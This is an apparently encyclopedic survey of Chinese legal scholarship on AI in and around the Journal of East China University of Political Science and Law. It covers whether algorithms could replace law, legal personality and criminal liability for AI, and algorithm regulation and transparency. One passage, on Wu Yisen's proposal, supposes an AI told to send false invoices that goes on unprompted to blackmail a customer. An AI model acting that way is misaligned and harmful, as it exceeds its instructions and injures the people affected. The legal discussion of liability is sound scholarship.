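# AI law in the Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law

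## The Journal and its publishing on AI

The *Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law* (华东政法大学学报, "the Journal") is a Chinese-language law journal from Shanghai. It has published on AI since at least 2018, when it ran an article by Yu Chengfeng on whether machine learning could take over the work that law does. An article by Zhang Xin on the control of algorithms followed in 2019. In 2024 the Journal ran several articles on digital law (数字法学), the Chinese research field that covers law on data, platforms, algorithms and AI. Many other Chinese law journals publish work on the same questions, often by the same people, so identifying what belongs to the Journal takes some care.

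A few terms recur in this writing. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A company has it, so a customer who buys a faulty kettle can sue the company that owns the shop and need not sue the clerk. An algorithm is a series of steps by which a computer turns inputs into a result, as when a delivery app picks a courier for an order. Generative AI, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter of complaint, is technology that produces text, pictures, sound, video or code. This definition of generative AI follows the lecture slides *AI与法律* ("AI and law") by Zhang Ni (2023), a librarian at Sichuan University. The slides also list legal questions that AI raises, including who pays when a driverless car injures someone and whether AI, or something derived from it, could become a new kind of legal subject.

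### The university, the Journal and its editor

The university (华东政法大学) dates its founding to June 1952, when the law, politics and sociology departments of nine institutions, including Fudan and Nanjing universities, merged into one college. It became a university, with its present name, in March 2007. The Journal predates that change, and Oriprobe's catalogue entry, *Journal of The East China University of Politics*, still lists the college as organiser and the Journal's editorial office as publisher. The entry describes the contents as mainly law, supplemented by other subjects.

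The university counts four "core" law journals among its publications, "core" being the usual Chinese word for journals on a recognised ranking list. Another of its journals, *Law Science* (法学), is easy to confuse with the Journal. It continues a title from 1956, according to Oriprobe's *Law Science*. It also has a quarterly English edition, which the Shanghai news site SHINE covered in *Turning over a new leaf with English Law Science journal*, so an English-language law article from this university may have nothing to do with the Journal.

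An author's employer also doesn't reliably show which journal published a paper. Liu Xianquan is a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, but his article *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), on whether generative AI could ever bear criminal responsibility, appeared in *Legal Forum*, a journal of the Shandong Law Society.

Ma Changshan, one of the best-known Chinese writers on digital law, was the Journal's editor-in-chief when he gave a guest lecture on AI and ethics at Jiangxi University of Science and Technology in December 2023, according to the host's notice, JXUST's *Professor Ma Changshan, East China University of Political Science and Law professor* (2023). At the time, he also edited the *Digital Law Review*, directed his university's digital law institute, chaired the digital law association of the Shanghai Law Society and led a large state-funded project on law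 for a digital society. The run of digital-law articles in 2024 is therefore unsurprising, since the person with the most say over the Journal's contents was also a leading promoter of the subject. This does not show that he commissioned them, and still less that he chose the articles by Yu and Zhang five years earlier.

A call for papers on the website of Fudan University's law school is a small sign of the Journal's standing outside its own university. The call, *征文编辑格式*, sets out fonts and headings in detail but refers authors to the Journal's citation rules for footnotes. Chinese law journals differ in how they cite, and the organisers evidently expected contributors to know the Journal's style or find it easily.

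Readers who don't know Chinese can best find the journal by its Chinese title or its ISSN, 1008-4622, because its English name varies between catalogues. Chinese indexes often include an English abstract and keywords, as in the entry for Song Weizhi (2024), *数字法学真的来了吗?* ("Has digital law really arrived?"), in *Modern Law Science*. The usual source for full texts is CNKI, the large Chinese database of academic journals, to which Wuhan University's *Law Review* directs its readers. Readers without Chinese depend on machine translation for anything beyond the abstract.

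### How a Chinese law journal fills its pages

*法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How law journals respond to digital law"), by Sun Jianwei (2026), gives the clearest account of how editors in this field work. Sun is deputy editor of *Oriental Law*, a journal of the Shanghai Law Society. As at journals anywhere, authors send in manuscripts, editors and outside experts point out gaps in the argument, and authors revise. Sun wants more reviewers who know both law and computing, since most legal theorists lack technical training and some, in Sun's view, get their idea of the technology from science fiction.

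When a new statute, technology or court case appears, some editors also choose a topic and invite people to write on it. For the third issue of 2024, *Oriental Law*'s editors asked young scholars who had not yet published there to write about humanoid robots. They divided the subject among the scholars, covering whether a robot can be a legal subject, what rights are at stake, who is liable and how the state should govern robots. Several articles on one theme in the same issue may therefore reflect an editor's plan as much as spontaneous interest.

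Themed columns serve a similar purpose. The second issue of 2025 of another Shanghai journal, the SJTU Law Review (2025), opens with a column on Xi Jinping's thought on the rule of law. The next column, on technological innovation and digital law, has four articles, about ride-sharing platforms, polluted public data, public law and platforms, and the risks of government data-sharing systems. None of the four titles mentions AI or an algorithm. An article on police searches of electronic data appears in the same issue under general research. A column heading is therefore a poor guide to how much a journal prints on AI.

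Authors care a great deal about where their work appears. Universities and indexes rank Chinese journals using the list of source journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI). The index entry for Song's article shows four ranking labels beside the name of *Modern Law Science*, including CSSCI, together with an impact factor, which measures how often other articles cite a journal's recent ones. Sun describes how this affects research. Academics under pressure to publish choose popular topics, where a passable article needs little more than a survey of existing work, and editors who want citations are tempted to favour the same topics. Sun complains of articles that list the risks of a new technology, propose remedies that do not match those risks, and add little useful knowledge.

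Sun's own journal competes for the same authors and citations, so the complaint is also an admission, which makes it more believable. A rise in the number of articles on AI partly reflects greater rewards for writing them.

### Why legal writing on AI grew from 2017

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. Law for ASEAN's *บทบาทและความรับผิดของ AI ในกระบวนการยุติธรรม กรณีศึกษาสาธารณรัฐประชาชนจีน*, a Thai government study of AI in Chinese justice, describes it as the country's first document to set an overall strategy for AI. The State Council aimed to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to bring AI into government as well as industry. This gave legal scholars an official reason to write about AI, and some also had a local reason in Shanghai. That October, Cui Yadong (2017), then president of Shanghai's high court,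 reported in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* that the city's courts were already introducing AI into their casework. Cui attributed the public excitement about AI to AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten human champions at the board game Go.

In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019) ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"), published in *Oriental Law*, the criminal lawyer Liu Yanhong described an explosion of articles on AI and criminal law from 2017, and suggested that it was perhaps linked to the signal the plan had sent. Liu thought many of these articles joined AI to some branch of law at random, or treated ordinary questions of applying the law as new questions about AI. Liu also recalled an earlier wave of enthusiasm in the 1970s and 1980s, which faded when it produced no useful legal programs.

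Sun's figures can be used to check the size of the growth. In March 2025, Sun searched CNKI for law articles in CSSCI journals using thirteen subject terms, including AI, algorithm, robot, large model, blockchain, personal information and network.

| Year | Digital-law articles | All law articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2017 | 912 | 8,926 | 10.2% |
| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
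| 2019 | 1,356 | 8,378 | 16.2% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 1,605 | 8,468 | 19.0% |
| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

The share more than doubled, but not all of the increase can be due to the plan. Output was already rising in 2017, and few of that year's articles can have been responses to the plan, because an article takes months to write and review. The share jumped in 2018 partly because the total number of law articles fell by about a thousand. Had the total held steady, the digital share would have been about 12%. The plan is a more plausible cause of the increase in 2019, when almost 300 more articles appeared than the year before.

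The largest yearly increase came in 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year, so legislation is a likelier cause. *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a survey by Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), divides the field into stages. In the first, scholars wrote mostly about "smart courts". In the second, while China was drafting its Civil Code and its Personal Information Protection Law, they moved on to privacy, platforms and the control of algorithms. Song and Zhao trace a third stage to a Communist Party plenum in 2019.

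The total hardly changed after 2022, so if generative AI brought many new articles, they must largely have replaced other digital-law articles. Sun's terms are too broad to show whether this happened, since "network" and "personal information" also cover much work unrelated to AI.

Official encouragement has continued. Sun notes that the central Party and government offices have named digital law as a new discipline that universities should develop faster. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, treats it as settled that China will step up research on AI legislation and then begin drafting. Government officials may therefore read articles that propose what such a law should contain.

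Courts' use of AI has lagged behind the writing about it. In *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), Zuo Weimin of Sichuan University found that Chinese policymakers and academics gave AI more attention than their counterparts in many countries, but that results in Chinese courts were disappointing. Zuo saw the reverse in the United States, where the national government gave less support but some local projects succeeded. Zuo's explanations include too little legal data, weak preparation, unsuitable research methods and the limits of the technology at the time. Much of the Chinese literature from these years is about what AI might do to law, because there was little experience of actual systems to draw on.

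### Counting the Journal's AI articles

An article counts as being about AI only if its title names AI, machine learning, algorithms, or a type of AI system, such as a robot or a generative model. Each article counts once, under its year of issue and the main question in its title. General articles on digital law go in a separate column.

Titles are available for one issue, no. 4 of 2024, from which Sun cites three articles. Zhao Jingwu's article on the concept of digital law counts as an AI article, under the theme of regulation, because its subtitle addresses what kind of AI law China needs. Zhang Zhijian's "Digital law really has arrived" and Li Hongtao's article on the cultural logic behind the growth of digital law are not counted because they are about digital law as a whole. All three would qualify under Sun's broader search terms.

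These are minimum figures even for that issue, because Sun was citing articles to support an argument and had no reason to list everything in the issue. Yu's article on AI and the function of law adds at least one for 2018, and Zhang Xin's on algorithm governance adds at least one for 2019, but the total for each year is unknown. Years without an entry have not been counted and may also have had articles on AI.

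Zhang Zhijian's title also places the Journal in a dispute. Earlier in 2024, Song Weizhi had asked in *Modern Law Science* whether digital law had really arrived, and answered no. Song saw the name as only a loose label for situations in which people use technology, with no theory of its own. Zhang's title repeats Song's almost word for word, without the question mark.

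## Whether AI can replace law or become a legal person

In *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"), Yu Chengfeng (2018) argued that machine learning could take away the one function that sets law apart. The article appeared in the Journal's second issue that year, when Yu was a lecturer at Beihang University in Beijing. It is theoretical, drawing on sociology, legal history and the technology of the time, and does not examine any court that had used AI. The last page lists Ma Changshan as the responsible editor, so Ma was handling articles on AI at the Journal years before its 2024 digital-law issue.

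### Why Yu thinks law could die

Yu starts from the work of Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who described society as a set of communication systems, such as law, science and the economy. Luhmann distinguished cognitive from normative expectations by what people do when events disappoint them. People revise a cognitive expectation, so someone who trusted the forecast and got soaked takes an umbrella next time. They keep a normative expectation even when it is disappointed. A lender whose borrower doesn't pay, for example, still holds that debts must be paid, and goes to court. Yu agrees with Luhmann that the core function of law is to keep normative expectations stable, rather than to punish crime or control behaviour.

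Yu calls the way law does this deep non-learning (深度不学习), a play on "deep learning", which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. If half the borrowers in a city stopped paying, a forecaster would change the forecast, but a court would still order each of them to pay. Courts also have to rule on every case, even when nobody can establish the facts. Yu finds the same attitude in the oldest trials. In a Chinese legend, the judge Gao Yao ended disputes in doubtful cases by using a goat that was said to butt the guilty and leave the innocent alone, though a goat can't find out the truth.

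Yu gives two reasons why societies didn't settle disputes scientifically instead. Testing and revising hypotheses is too slow to keep up with disputes, and, as the philosopher David Hume argued, facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. Fixed rules also reduce the need to negotiate. A bicycle's owner, for example, doesn't have to persuade each passer-by to leave it alone, because the rule of ownership applies to everyone.

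In Yu's account, law learns through set procedures, as when legislatures amend statutes, and this lets it keep its existing rules in individual cases. The gap between when a problem appears and when the rule changes matters because people can rely on the rule in the meantime. Yu, who credits conversations with the legal scholar Gao Hongjun for this point, thinks that law in its familiar form dies when the gap shrinks to nothing.

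Yu says machine learning has no such gap. By the textbook definition Yu uses, a program learns if its performance on a task improves with experience. It uses the latest data to decide its next step and doesn't have to keep a rule that the data contradict. A printed code had to serve everyone because nobody could print a new version for each case, and Yu calls the French Civil Code a rough algorithm for that reason. Yu argues that once computing power is plentiful, a machine can weigh the details of each case more cheaply than officials can apply a general rule, so people have less reason to keep the rule.

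This step is the weakest in the argument. Yu gave two reasons for not learning, and cheap computing addresses only the first, which was cost. It doesn't address the second, Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what ought to be done. Exact data on how many borrowers default doesn't establish whether they ought to pay. Somebody has to give the machine a goal, and choosing that goal is a normative decision. Yu also appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which Yu takes to mean that all sufficiently powerful computing devices can imitate one another, and suggests that machine learning might imitate a legal system too. But the thesis is about what computers can calculate, and leaves open whether a legal judgment is a calculation.

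### Small laws and experimental law

Yu saw signs that law was already beginning to learn. One is "small laws" (小法律), Yu's term for rules that a machine extracts from large amounts of data for one setting and adjusts as people respond. Traditional law, by contrast, applies a few big rules to countless small events. The data for a small law needn't come from real cases. For example, a town could test a parking charge on thousands of simulated drivers, introduce it on one street, and let the software change the price every hour as the street fills up.

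Small laws depend on constant observation of the people they govern. To describe the network of accounts, scoring systems and algorithms that track and rate people in daily life, Yu cites Hu Ling's "Beyond code" (超越代码), from the Journal's previous issue. Its subtitle gives the subject as control and production from cyberspace to the physical world. In another 2018 article, *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴*, published in *Oriental Law*, Hu, a legal scholar at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, asks who controls the "architecture" of cyberspace, or the way online spaces are built, since this shapes what people can do there. Hu traces architecture to the companies that grew up with it and stresses users' ability to choose, whereas Yu more often writes as if technology advanced by itself.

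Experimental law, Yu's other example, comes from Germany and doesn't require a computer. A legislature passes a statute with an expiry date and a duty to evaluate it, for instance through a commission that must report on the results. Yu also lists related German devices, including official decisions that an authority may revise as knowledge of a risk improves, and statutes that refer to the current state of technology without fixing a standard. Yu thinks experimental law deeply challenges the principle that people must obey the law as it stands. That overstates the challenge, because a trial statute binds everyone until it expires, even while it is being evaluated. Experimental law shortens the delay between a problem arising and the legislature amending the law, but doesn't eliminate it.

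### Three levels of automation

Yu sorts legal technology into three levels, according to how much it changes the non-learning nature of law. At the first level, software searches statutes, reviews and drafts documents, gives advice and predicts case outcomes. This speeds up legal work without changing the nature of law, since a lawyer who finds the right provision quickly still has to argue from it.

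Prediction does not fit this level well, because Yu warns on the next page that it can change the expectations themselves. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will in fact do. If every landlord had a reliable forecast that tenants never sue over small deposits, many would stop asking whether they owed the money. Even first-level software could therefore weaken normative expectations if enough people planned their conduct around it.

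At the second level, people go from not daring to break the law to being unable to. Yu's example is code in a self-driving car that prevents speeding and drink-driving. Suppose a human driver is taking a passenger with a heart attack to hospital on an empty road, and similar code keeps the car to the 60 km/h speed limit. Without the code, the driver could go at 90 and explain afterwards to the police or a court, which might accept the emergency as an excuse. With it, the driver can't break the limit, so no court ever considers the excuse.

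The designers could add an emergency button, but someone would have to decide afterwards whether a driver who pressed it had a real emergency, which is what courts do now. The designers also can't work out what to write from existing doctrine. The criminal lawyer Pi Yong concludes in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, on the criminal liability of self-driving car makers, that the law of necessity can't supply a lawful and reasonable solution for algorithms that handle emergencies. The limiter is also an odd example of learning, because it enforces a fixed number more rigidly than any traffic court would.

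At the third level, Yu says, people no longer need to break the law. The main example is the smart contract, a program that carries out a deal automatically when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Yu expects the code to act as the arbitrator and leave legal institutions with nothing to do. This works as long as both sides accept the code. But suppose a café agrees to pay 10,000 yuan for coffee beans on delivery, and the programmer types an extra zero. When the beans arrive, the program transfers 100,000 yuan. The seller says the code was the contract, while the café says the code copied the contract wrongly. Running the program again can't settle the dispute, because they disagree about whether the program is correct. They need a third party to work out what they agreed, using a standard from outside the code.

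Yu recognizes an older form of this difficulty. Many international contracts appoint the arbitrator who will later judge whether the contract is valid, and lawyers manage this circularity by sending the dispute to someone outside. Yu claims that smart contracts remove the circularity by handling everything inside the program, but it returns in the café's case.

### Yu's doubts, and the article of 2024

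Yu is less certain in the last pages than in the title. Yu asks whether anyone can turn legal concepts such as fairness, intent and negligence into something a machine can compute. The law treats a driver who hits a pedestrian on purpose very differently from one who does so through inattention, even if both were driving at the same speed. Yu reports research suggesting that engineers can describe values statistically and write them into "ethical algorithms", but still asks how Kant's ethics, in which duties hold whatever the consequences, could become Bentham's, which adds up pleasure and pain.

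The other doubt is about democracy. Law can justifiably ignore objections in an individual case because citizens can argue about the rule itself and vote out those who made it. They have no such control over code that a company writes and keeps secret. Yu warns that code written for a narrow commercial or technical purpose may become non-learning in its own way, since nobody affected by it can make it change. This is a better objection to Yu's own thesis than anything in the discussion of moral concepts, because it means replacing law with algorithms wouldn't necessarily replace non-learning with learning.

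Yu also points out, following the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that some freedoms survived because enforcement was expensive. Copyright owners could never charge for every quotation, and the law of fair use developed under that constraint. Software can count every quotation and bill for it. Yu wants constitutional rights to limit such uses of software and asks where the warning thresholds should lie. The article nevertheless ends with the possible death of law, after claiming that magic, religion and morality have already lost their public role as sources of norms. Yu asserts this history in a few lines and doesn't explain why law should lose its role too.

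Yu's later work on the subject appeared in other journals. *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革*, published in *Science and Society* in 2019, turned to the power of information companies and the legal strategy China should adopt. *法律人工智能新范式* ("A new paradigm for legal AI"), published in *Peking University Law Journal* in 2024, treated the conflict between law and machine learning as a design problem.

The 2024 article uses two more ideas from Luhmann's theory. Normative closure means that only law determines what is legal. Cognitive openness means that law takes in facts from outside. A court that hears a doctor's evidence is open to medical facts, but legal rules determine what those facts mean for the verdict. Yu argues that the two main kinds of legal AI each have only one of these properties. Systems that work from rules written by experts are closed, and fail in situations the experts didn't foresee. Systems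 that learn from data are open, but they find correlations and can't justify a result in legal terms.

Yu's 2018 article centred on the contrast between a machine that always learns and a law that never does. Here Yu gives up a good part of that contrast, observing that a model largely stops adjusting when its training ends and can't recognise a change in the law for which it has no training data. Current language models are less rigid than this, since they can apply a new statute included in the prompt, although their stored parameters stay the same.

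Yu's more specific worry, in 2024, is that laws tailored to each person would erode equality before the law, and that software might sort people by characteristics that reproduce old discrimination. A general speed limit, for example, reflects the average driver because legislators couldn't know each driver's skill. With enough data, they could give every driver a separate limit. This might even help a driver on the way to hospital, if the variables included medical emergencies.

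When the police send more officers to a district with a high crime forecast, other districts lose officers, and Yu cites research suggesting that total crime may rise. The forecast is also hard to check because the extra officers change what happens.

Yu's remedy is to divide the work. Systems with fixed rules would handle simple cases, and regulatory systems would serve policy goals such as fewer accidents. A further layer, "reflective law", would restrain the regulatory systems by protecting digital rights and letting people challenge decisions. Courts, which would also be AI systems, would reason by analogy from earlier cases. They stay at the centre because only they must decide even when information is missing. Legislation, regulation and contracts bring in facts and demands from the rest of society. Yu offers no method for building such courts, and admits that attempts to combine rule-based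 and data-based AI are still exploratory. The article is most useful as a list of what a replacement for courts would have to do.

### AI as a legal person

Yu's 2018 article approaches legal personality through modern law's separation of the law of persons, who hold rights, from the law of things, which persons own and use. Yu argues that this division suits a factory, where the worker and the machine are plainly distinct, but is harder to apply when people and machines mix. If someone damages a brain implant that controls its owner's tremor, it's unclear whether they have broken a thing or injured a person. Yu says on the final page, however, that rebuilding the law of persons and things is not AI's greatest challenge to law.

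Searches found no article in the Journal on legal personality for AI or AI's criminal responsibility, though it may have published one. The main positions on these questions come from other journals.

Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024) reject legal personality for AI in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, published in a journal on cybersecurity and data governance. They argue that an AI system can be copied and so isn't a distinct individual, that humans control it, and that it owns no property from which to pay damages. But a company also owns nothing until the law allows it to. In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, Shi Guanbin (2019) proposes compulsory insurance to cover damages, serving the same function as a company's registered capital. Shi finds no doctrinal obstacle to making AI a legal person but sees no urgent need, since existing law is still adequate.

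However, insurance doesn't require a new legal person. In *Jianghan Academic*, Zhang Jiaji, Tie Yiran and Zhou Xin (2025) propose that producers carry compulsory insurance for self-driving cars and that neither weak nor strong AI be given legal personality. An injured pedestrian would be paid whether or not the AI was a legal person. The case for legal personality therefore has to rest on some other benefit, most likely in contracts.

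Guo Shaofei (2024) proposes in *代理视域下人工智能体缔约研究* giving AI a limited legal personality and treating it as its user's agent, as a sales clerk is the agent of a shop. If someone tells an AI system to order four boxes of paper and it orders six, the user normally bears the risk. The user escapes only if the system strays so far from the instructions that the result is grossly unfair, as it might be with four thousand boxes. The paper appeared in the journal of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, which is a different institution from East China University of Political Science and Law.

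That exception exposes the weakness of the scheme. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the other party can often claim against the agent. An AI agent without assets can't pay, so the paper supplier bears the loss. In all other cases the user pays, as they would if the law treated the AI as their tool. *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (Yuan Zeng, 2020), published in Shanghai University's social science journal, has much the same problem. It also favours limited personality, but makes "piercing the AI veil" the primary rule of liability, so that claims reach the people behind the system. If courts routinely pierce the veil, it's hard to see what purpose the personality serves.

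*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (*Legal Forum*, 2024) makes the bolder proposal of giving AI the limited capacity that civil law gives an older child, with a human guardian. It criticises the other theories as inconsistent, but its own comparison is problematic because guardianship exists largely to protect the child's interests until the child grows up, while the proposal would use it mainly to assign responsibility for harm to others.

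In criminal law, where compensation is no longer the main issue, Liu Xianquan accepts that today's generative AI is still weak AI, but argues that neither the lack of a human body, life or a brain nor the poor fit of current punishments rules out criminal responsibility. Liu thinks that such systems may be subject to moral as well as natural laws, and infers that they may have free will. This inference is weak, because showing that nothing excludes free will does not show that it exists.

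Ye Liangfang argues in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (*Global Law Review*) that AI can't have consciousness or free will, and can't feel the pain of punishment. Ye's certainty that AI could never become conscious is open to question, but the point about punishment is persuasive even without it. A court can order a program deleted, which may protect the public, but it makes little sense to call this a penalty if nobody suffers it. In the same journal, Yu Chong argues in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* that criminal law should judge the conduct of developers and, like Liu Yanhong, complains of scholarship that drifts into science fiction.

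The most recent proposal, Wu Yisen's *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* (2025), published in *The Jurist* (法学家), would recognise certain AI systems as acting subjects that lack criminal responsibility, without punishing them. The law already treats small children this way, since they can do a harmful act without being criminally liable for it. Wu argues that the theory of AI responsibility gives no point at which it should start to apply, while treating AI as a mere tool ignores its autonomy. If a fraudster set an AI system to send false invoices and it went on, unprompted, to blackmail a customer, Wu would have a court treat the AI like an accomplice who went beyond the plan, and ask how far the fraudster answers for the excess. But Wu's test requires the AI to have autonomous awareness when it acts. A court would have to establish that first, and Liu and Ye disagree on this point.

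## How to regulate algorithms and generative AI

The year after Yu asked whether code might displace law, the Journal published Zhang Xin's *从算法危机到算法信任* ("From algorithm crisis to algorithm trust") in its sixth issue of 2019. The subtitle refers to a range of approaches to algorithm governance and a path suited to China. Algorithm governance covers the legal, technical and organisational means of controlling automated decisions.

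Huang Weiwen's *算法信任的法律性质* ("The legal nature of algorithmic trust"), a later article published in *Global Law Review* in 2025, cites Zhang's article page by page. Huang cites pages 21 and 22 for individual rights, which let people intervene in automated decisions about themselves. Pages 23 to 25 are cited for outside accountability, in which a specialist agency or other external body supervises the algorithm, and pages 26 to 30 for technical trustworthiness, meaning that the system itself works safely and reliably. Zhang's article ends with those pages, so its proposal for China probably gave technical reliability a large place. Huang's footnotes record only Zhang's topics, not the supporting arguments.

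### What a refused borrower would get

Suppose a shop owner applies online for a loan of 50,000 yuan. The lender's software scores the applicant at 580, below the required 600, and rejects the application. It deducted 40 points for a repayment missed by someone else with the same name. With correct data, the applicant would have scored 620 and received the loan.

If the lender published its source code, the applicant could learn that a missed repayment lowers the score by 40 points, but not that the lender had the wrong record. Publishing the code would be more useful to a researcher checking whether the formula was fair to borrowers in general.

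An explanation of the individual decision would help this applicant most. If the shop owner learned that a missed repayment had lowered the score, they could point out the mistake and ask for a new decision. But an explanation wouldn't get a loan for someone who was refused because an unfair formula was applied to accurate data. Huang also thinks relying on individual rights puts too heavy a burden on ordinary people, who often can't understand the system and may face a company that asserts rights of its own.

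In 2021, Zhang wrote about another approach, algorithmic impact assessment, in *Studies in Law and Business* (法商研究). The assessment takes place before a system goes into use. The lender might run the software on old applications, notice that it confuses people with common names, and fix the matching. This could spare thousands of people a wrong refusal, but it does not help anyone the software has already refused, and it works only if the lender looks for the right problems.

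Finally, the applicant could claim damages. If another lender charges 15% a year instead of 8%, the same loan costs an extra 3,500 yuan over a year. Few people would sue over that amount, and they can't sue at all if they don't know about the mistake, so liability depends partly on the explanation.

Chinese law now has some version of each approach, mostly in the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 24 requires automated decision-making to be transparent and its results fair. A person can demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse it if it was made by automated means alone. The shop owner could use this to get a human to review the application, but it gives no right to the loan. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal information for automated decisions. Under Article 69, a company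 that causes damage by mishandling personal information has to pay unless it proves it was not at fault, so the shop owner wouldn't have to prove carelessness. None of these articles requires the lender to publish its code.

The rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, matter less to this applicant because they are aimed at online services that select, rank or push content. Providers must tell users in general terms how their algorithms work and let them switch off personalised recommendations. Providers able to influence public opinion must also file details with the authorities. The shop owner could use these rules to stop an app from pushing loan advertisements, but would need the Personal Information Protection Law to challenge the refusal.

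### The dispute over transparency

Two other journals also published articles on controlling algorithms in their sixth issues of 2019, and both articles were sceptical of full disclosure. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), in *Global Law Review*, Shen Weiwei (2019) argued that transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose information such as source code, input data and results before anything has gone wrong.

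Disclosure may not be feasible because it conflicts with other interests. If an airport published the program that picks passengers for extra checks, terrorists could work out how to avoid selection. Google once published its criteria for ranking websites, but became more secretive after junk sites used them to climb the results. Shen regards lending as the typical case of a conflict with private rights, since financial companies invoke trade secrets, patents, copyright, their customers' privacy and even trademarks to avoid disclosure.

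Shen does accept disclosure for voting machines, because voters can't change the result by knowing how the machine counts. The same test gives mixed results for credit scores. Publishing a rule that late repayments lower scores does little harm, because borrowers can respond by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. But a rule that marks down applications sent at three in the morning becomes useless once published, because borrowers can apply at noon instead.

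Even where disclosure is feasible, Shen doubts that it achieves much. Most people can't read code, large systems consist of many parts that interact unpredictably, and companies can bury the important information under irrelevant material. Experts miss things too. The code containing Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, was open for anyone to inspect, but no one found the flaw for two years.

Some of Shen's technical arguments prove less than they seem to. Shen cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, as proof that some algorithms are unknowable. The theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way. An expert may still be able to find out how one credit score treats missed repayments. Shen also argues that machine-learning algorithms change so constantly that any disclosed version is already out of date. That may be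 true of a spam filter that updates its blacklist all day, but a lender can keep a copy of the version that scored each applicant.

A better objection is that people may doubt whether the published rule was the one used in their own case. Shen gives the example of Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program called COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend. The example is odd because, as Shen mentions elsewhere in the article, the company behind COMPAS kept its workings secret, claiming they were a trade secret. But the difficulty is real, and a footnote lists technical solutions, including cryptographic commitments. Before launch, the lender would run its scoring program through a mathematical function and give the resulting short code to a regulator. In a dispute, a court could examine the program in private, check that it still produced the same code, and rerun the shop owner's application,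 so the lender would not have to publish anything else.

Shen prefers to hold people accountable after harm occurs, and takes the legal treatment of file-sharing software as the model. American courts eventually shifted their focus from whether such a network had a central server to whether the company had contributed to copyright infringement. The comparison fits lending less well, because a record company could easily see that people were sharing its songs, while a borrower who is refused a loan sees only the refusal. Shen concedes that disclosure may sometimes help to establish the facts. In lending it would help in most cases, because the lender holds the evidence.

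Shen also appeals to seven principles published in 2017 by the Association for Computing Machinery, an American body of computing professionals, and reads most of them as regulation after the event. But under these principles, organisations should explain their decisions, keep records for audit, and test regularly for discrimination, all of which a lender could do before it wrongly refused anyone a loan.

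The other article, Xu Feng's *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* (2019) ("Legal regulation of the AI algorithm black box"), in *Oriental Law*, takes automated investment advice as its main example. Xu Feng also treats secrecy as the rule and disclosure as the exception, but thinks people still have a right to fair treatment and need a short account of the algorithm's assumptions, limits, logic, risks and major changes. Xu Feng would add filing with the authorities, a right to an explanation, testing and supervision by third parties. Article 24 is closer to this position than to the one Shen attacked, since it requires decisions to be transparent but does not require disclosure of the code.

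Work on financial platforms has since moved towards combining the approaches. In *生成式AI下超大金融服务平台滥用算法权力的风险规制* (2024), published in the journal of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Cheng Xuejun writes that Europe stresses transparency and levels of risk, while the United States stresses accountability and fair competition. Cheng recommends that China draw on fairness, transparency and accountability together.

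### What it means to trust an algorithm

Zhang's title names trust as the goal of regulation. Huang asks what that goal means in law and rejects three answers. The first is that trust is a feeling, but a lender could make customers feel confident by deleting complaints, which the law should not reward.

According to the second answer, trusting an algorithm means relying on its being trustworthy, either because it performs well or because its results meet legal and moral standards. Huang cites Zhang for both versions. Huang objects that people still distrust self-driving cars even if the cars are much safer than human drivers, so trust can't be a matter of statistics. This objection doesn't fit well with the first step. If feelings don't settle whether trust exists, then the public's unease about a safe car doesn't show that good performance is insufficient, because people may just be mistaken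 about the car.

The third answer equates trust in an algorithm with trust in the rules that govern it. Huang replies that rules may be necessary for trust without being part of it, as sunlight is necessary for life but, unlike protein, isn't part of a living body. This distinction affects how firmly the law must insist on a given right, because lawmakers can adapt a right to circumstances if it is an outside condition for trust, but can never do without one that is part of trust itself.

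Huang describes algorithmic trust as a relationship in which a user entrusts a task to a provider and the provider responds to the user's legitimate expectations. Its three elements are that the algorithm can do the task, that it serves the user's goal, and that the user has a reasonable way of knowing both. Serving the goal can mean going beyond a promise. For example, a care robot told to keep a patient with Alzheimer's disease indoors should help the patient outside if the building catches fire. Huang requires the provider to weigh the user's interests fairly, but not to be kind.

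This account suits an investment adviser better than a credit score. The shop owner hasn't entrusted the scoring to anyone. The lender uses the score to protect its own money, and refusing an honest applicant whose income looks uncertain may do that well. Huang recognises that the interests of providers and users can conflict, and also holds that trust requires choice. If every lender buys the same score, by Huang's standard the applicant depends on it rather than trusts it. The law would still have to protect the applicant, so trust can't be the only basis for regulating algorithms.

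Huang's practical proposal still holds despite this objection. Providers should first give users a simple way to check the evidence themselves. Where that is too difficult or costly, experts, auditors and the authorities should check it for them. The shop owner could then verify the repayment record, and an auditor could examine the formula.

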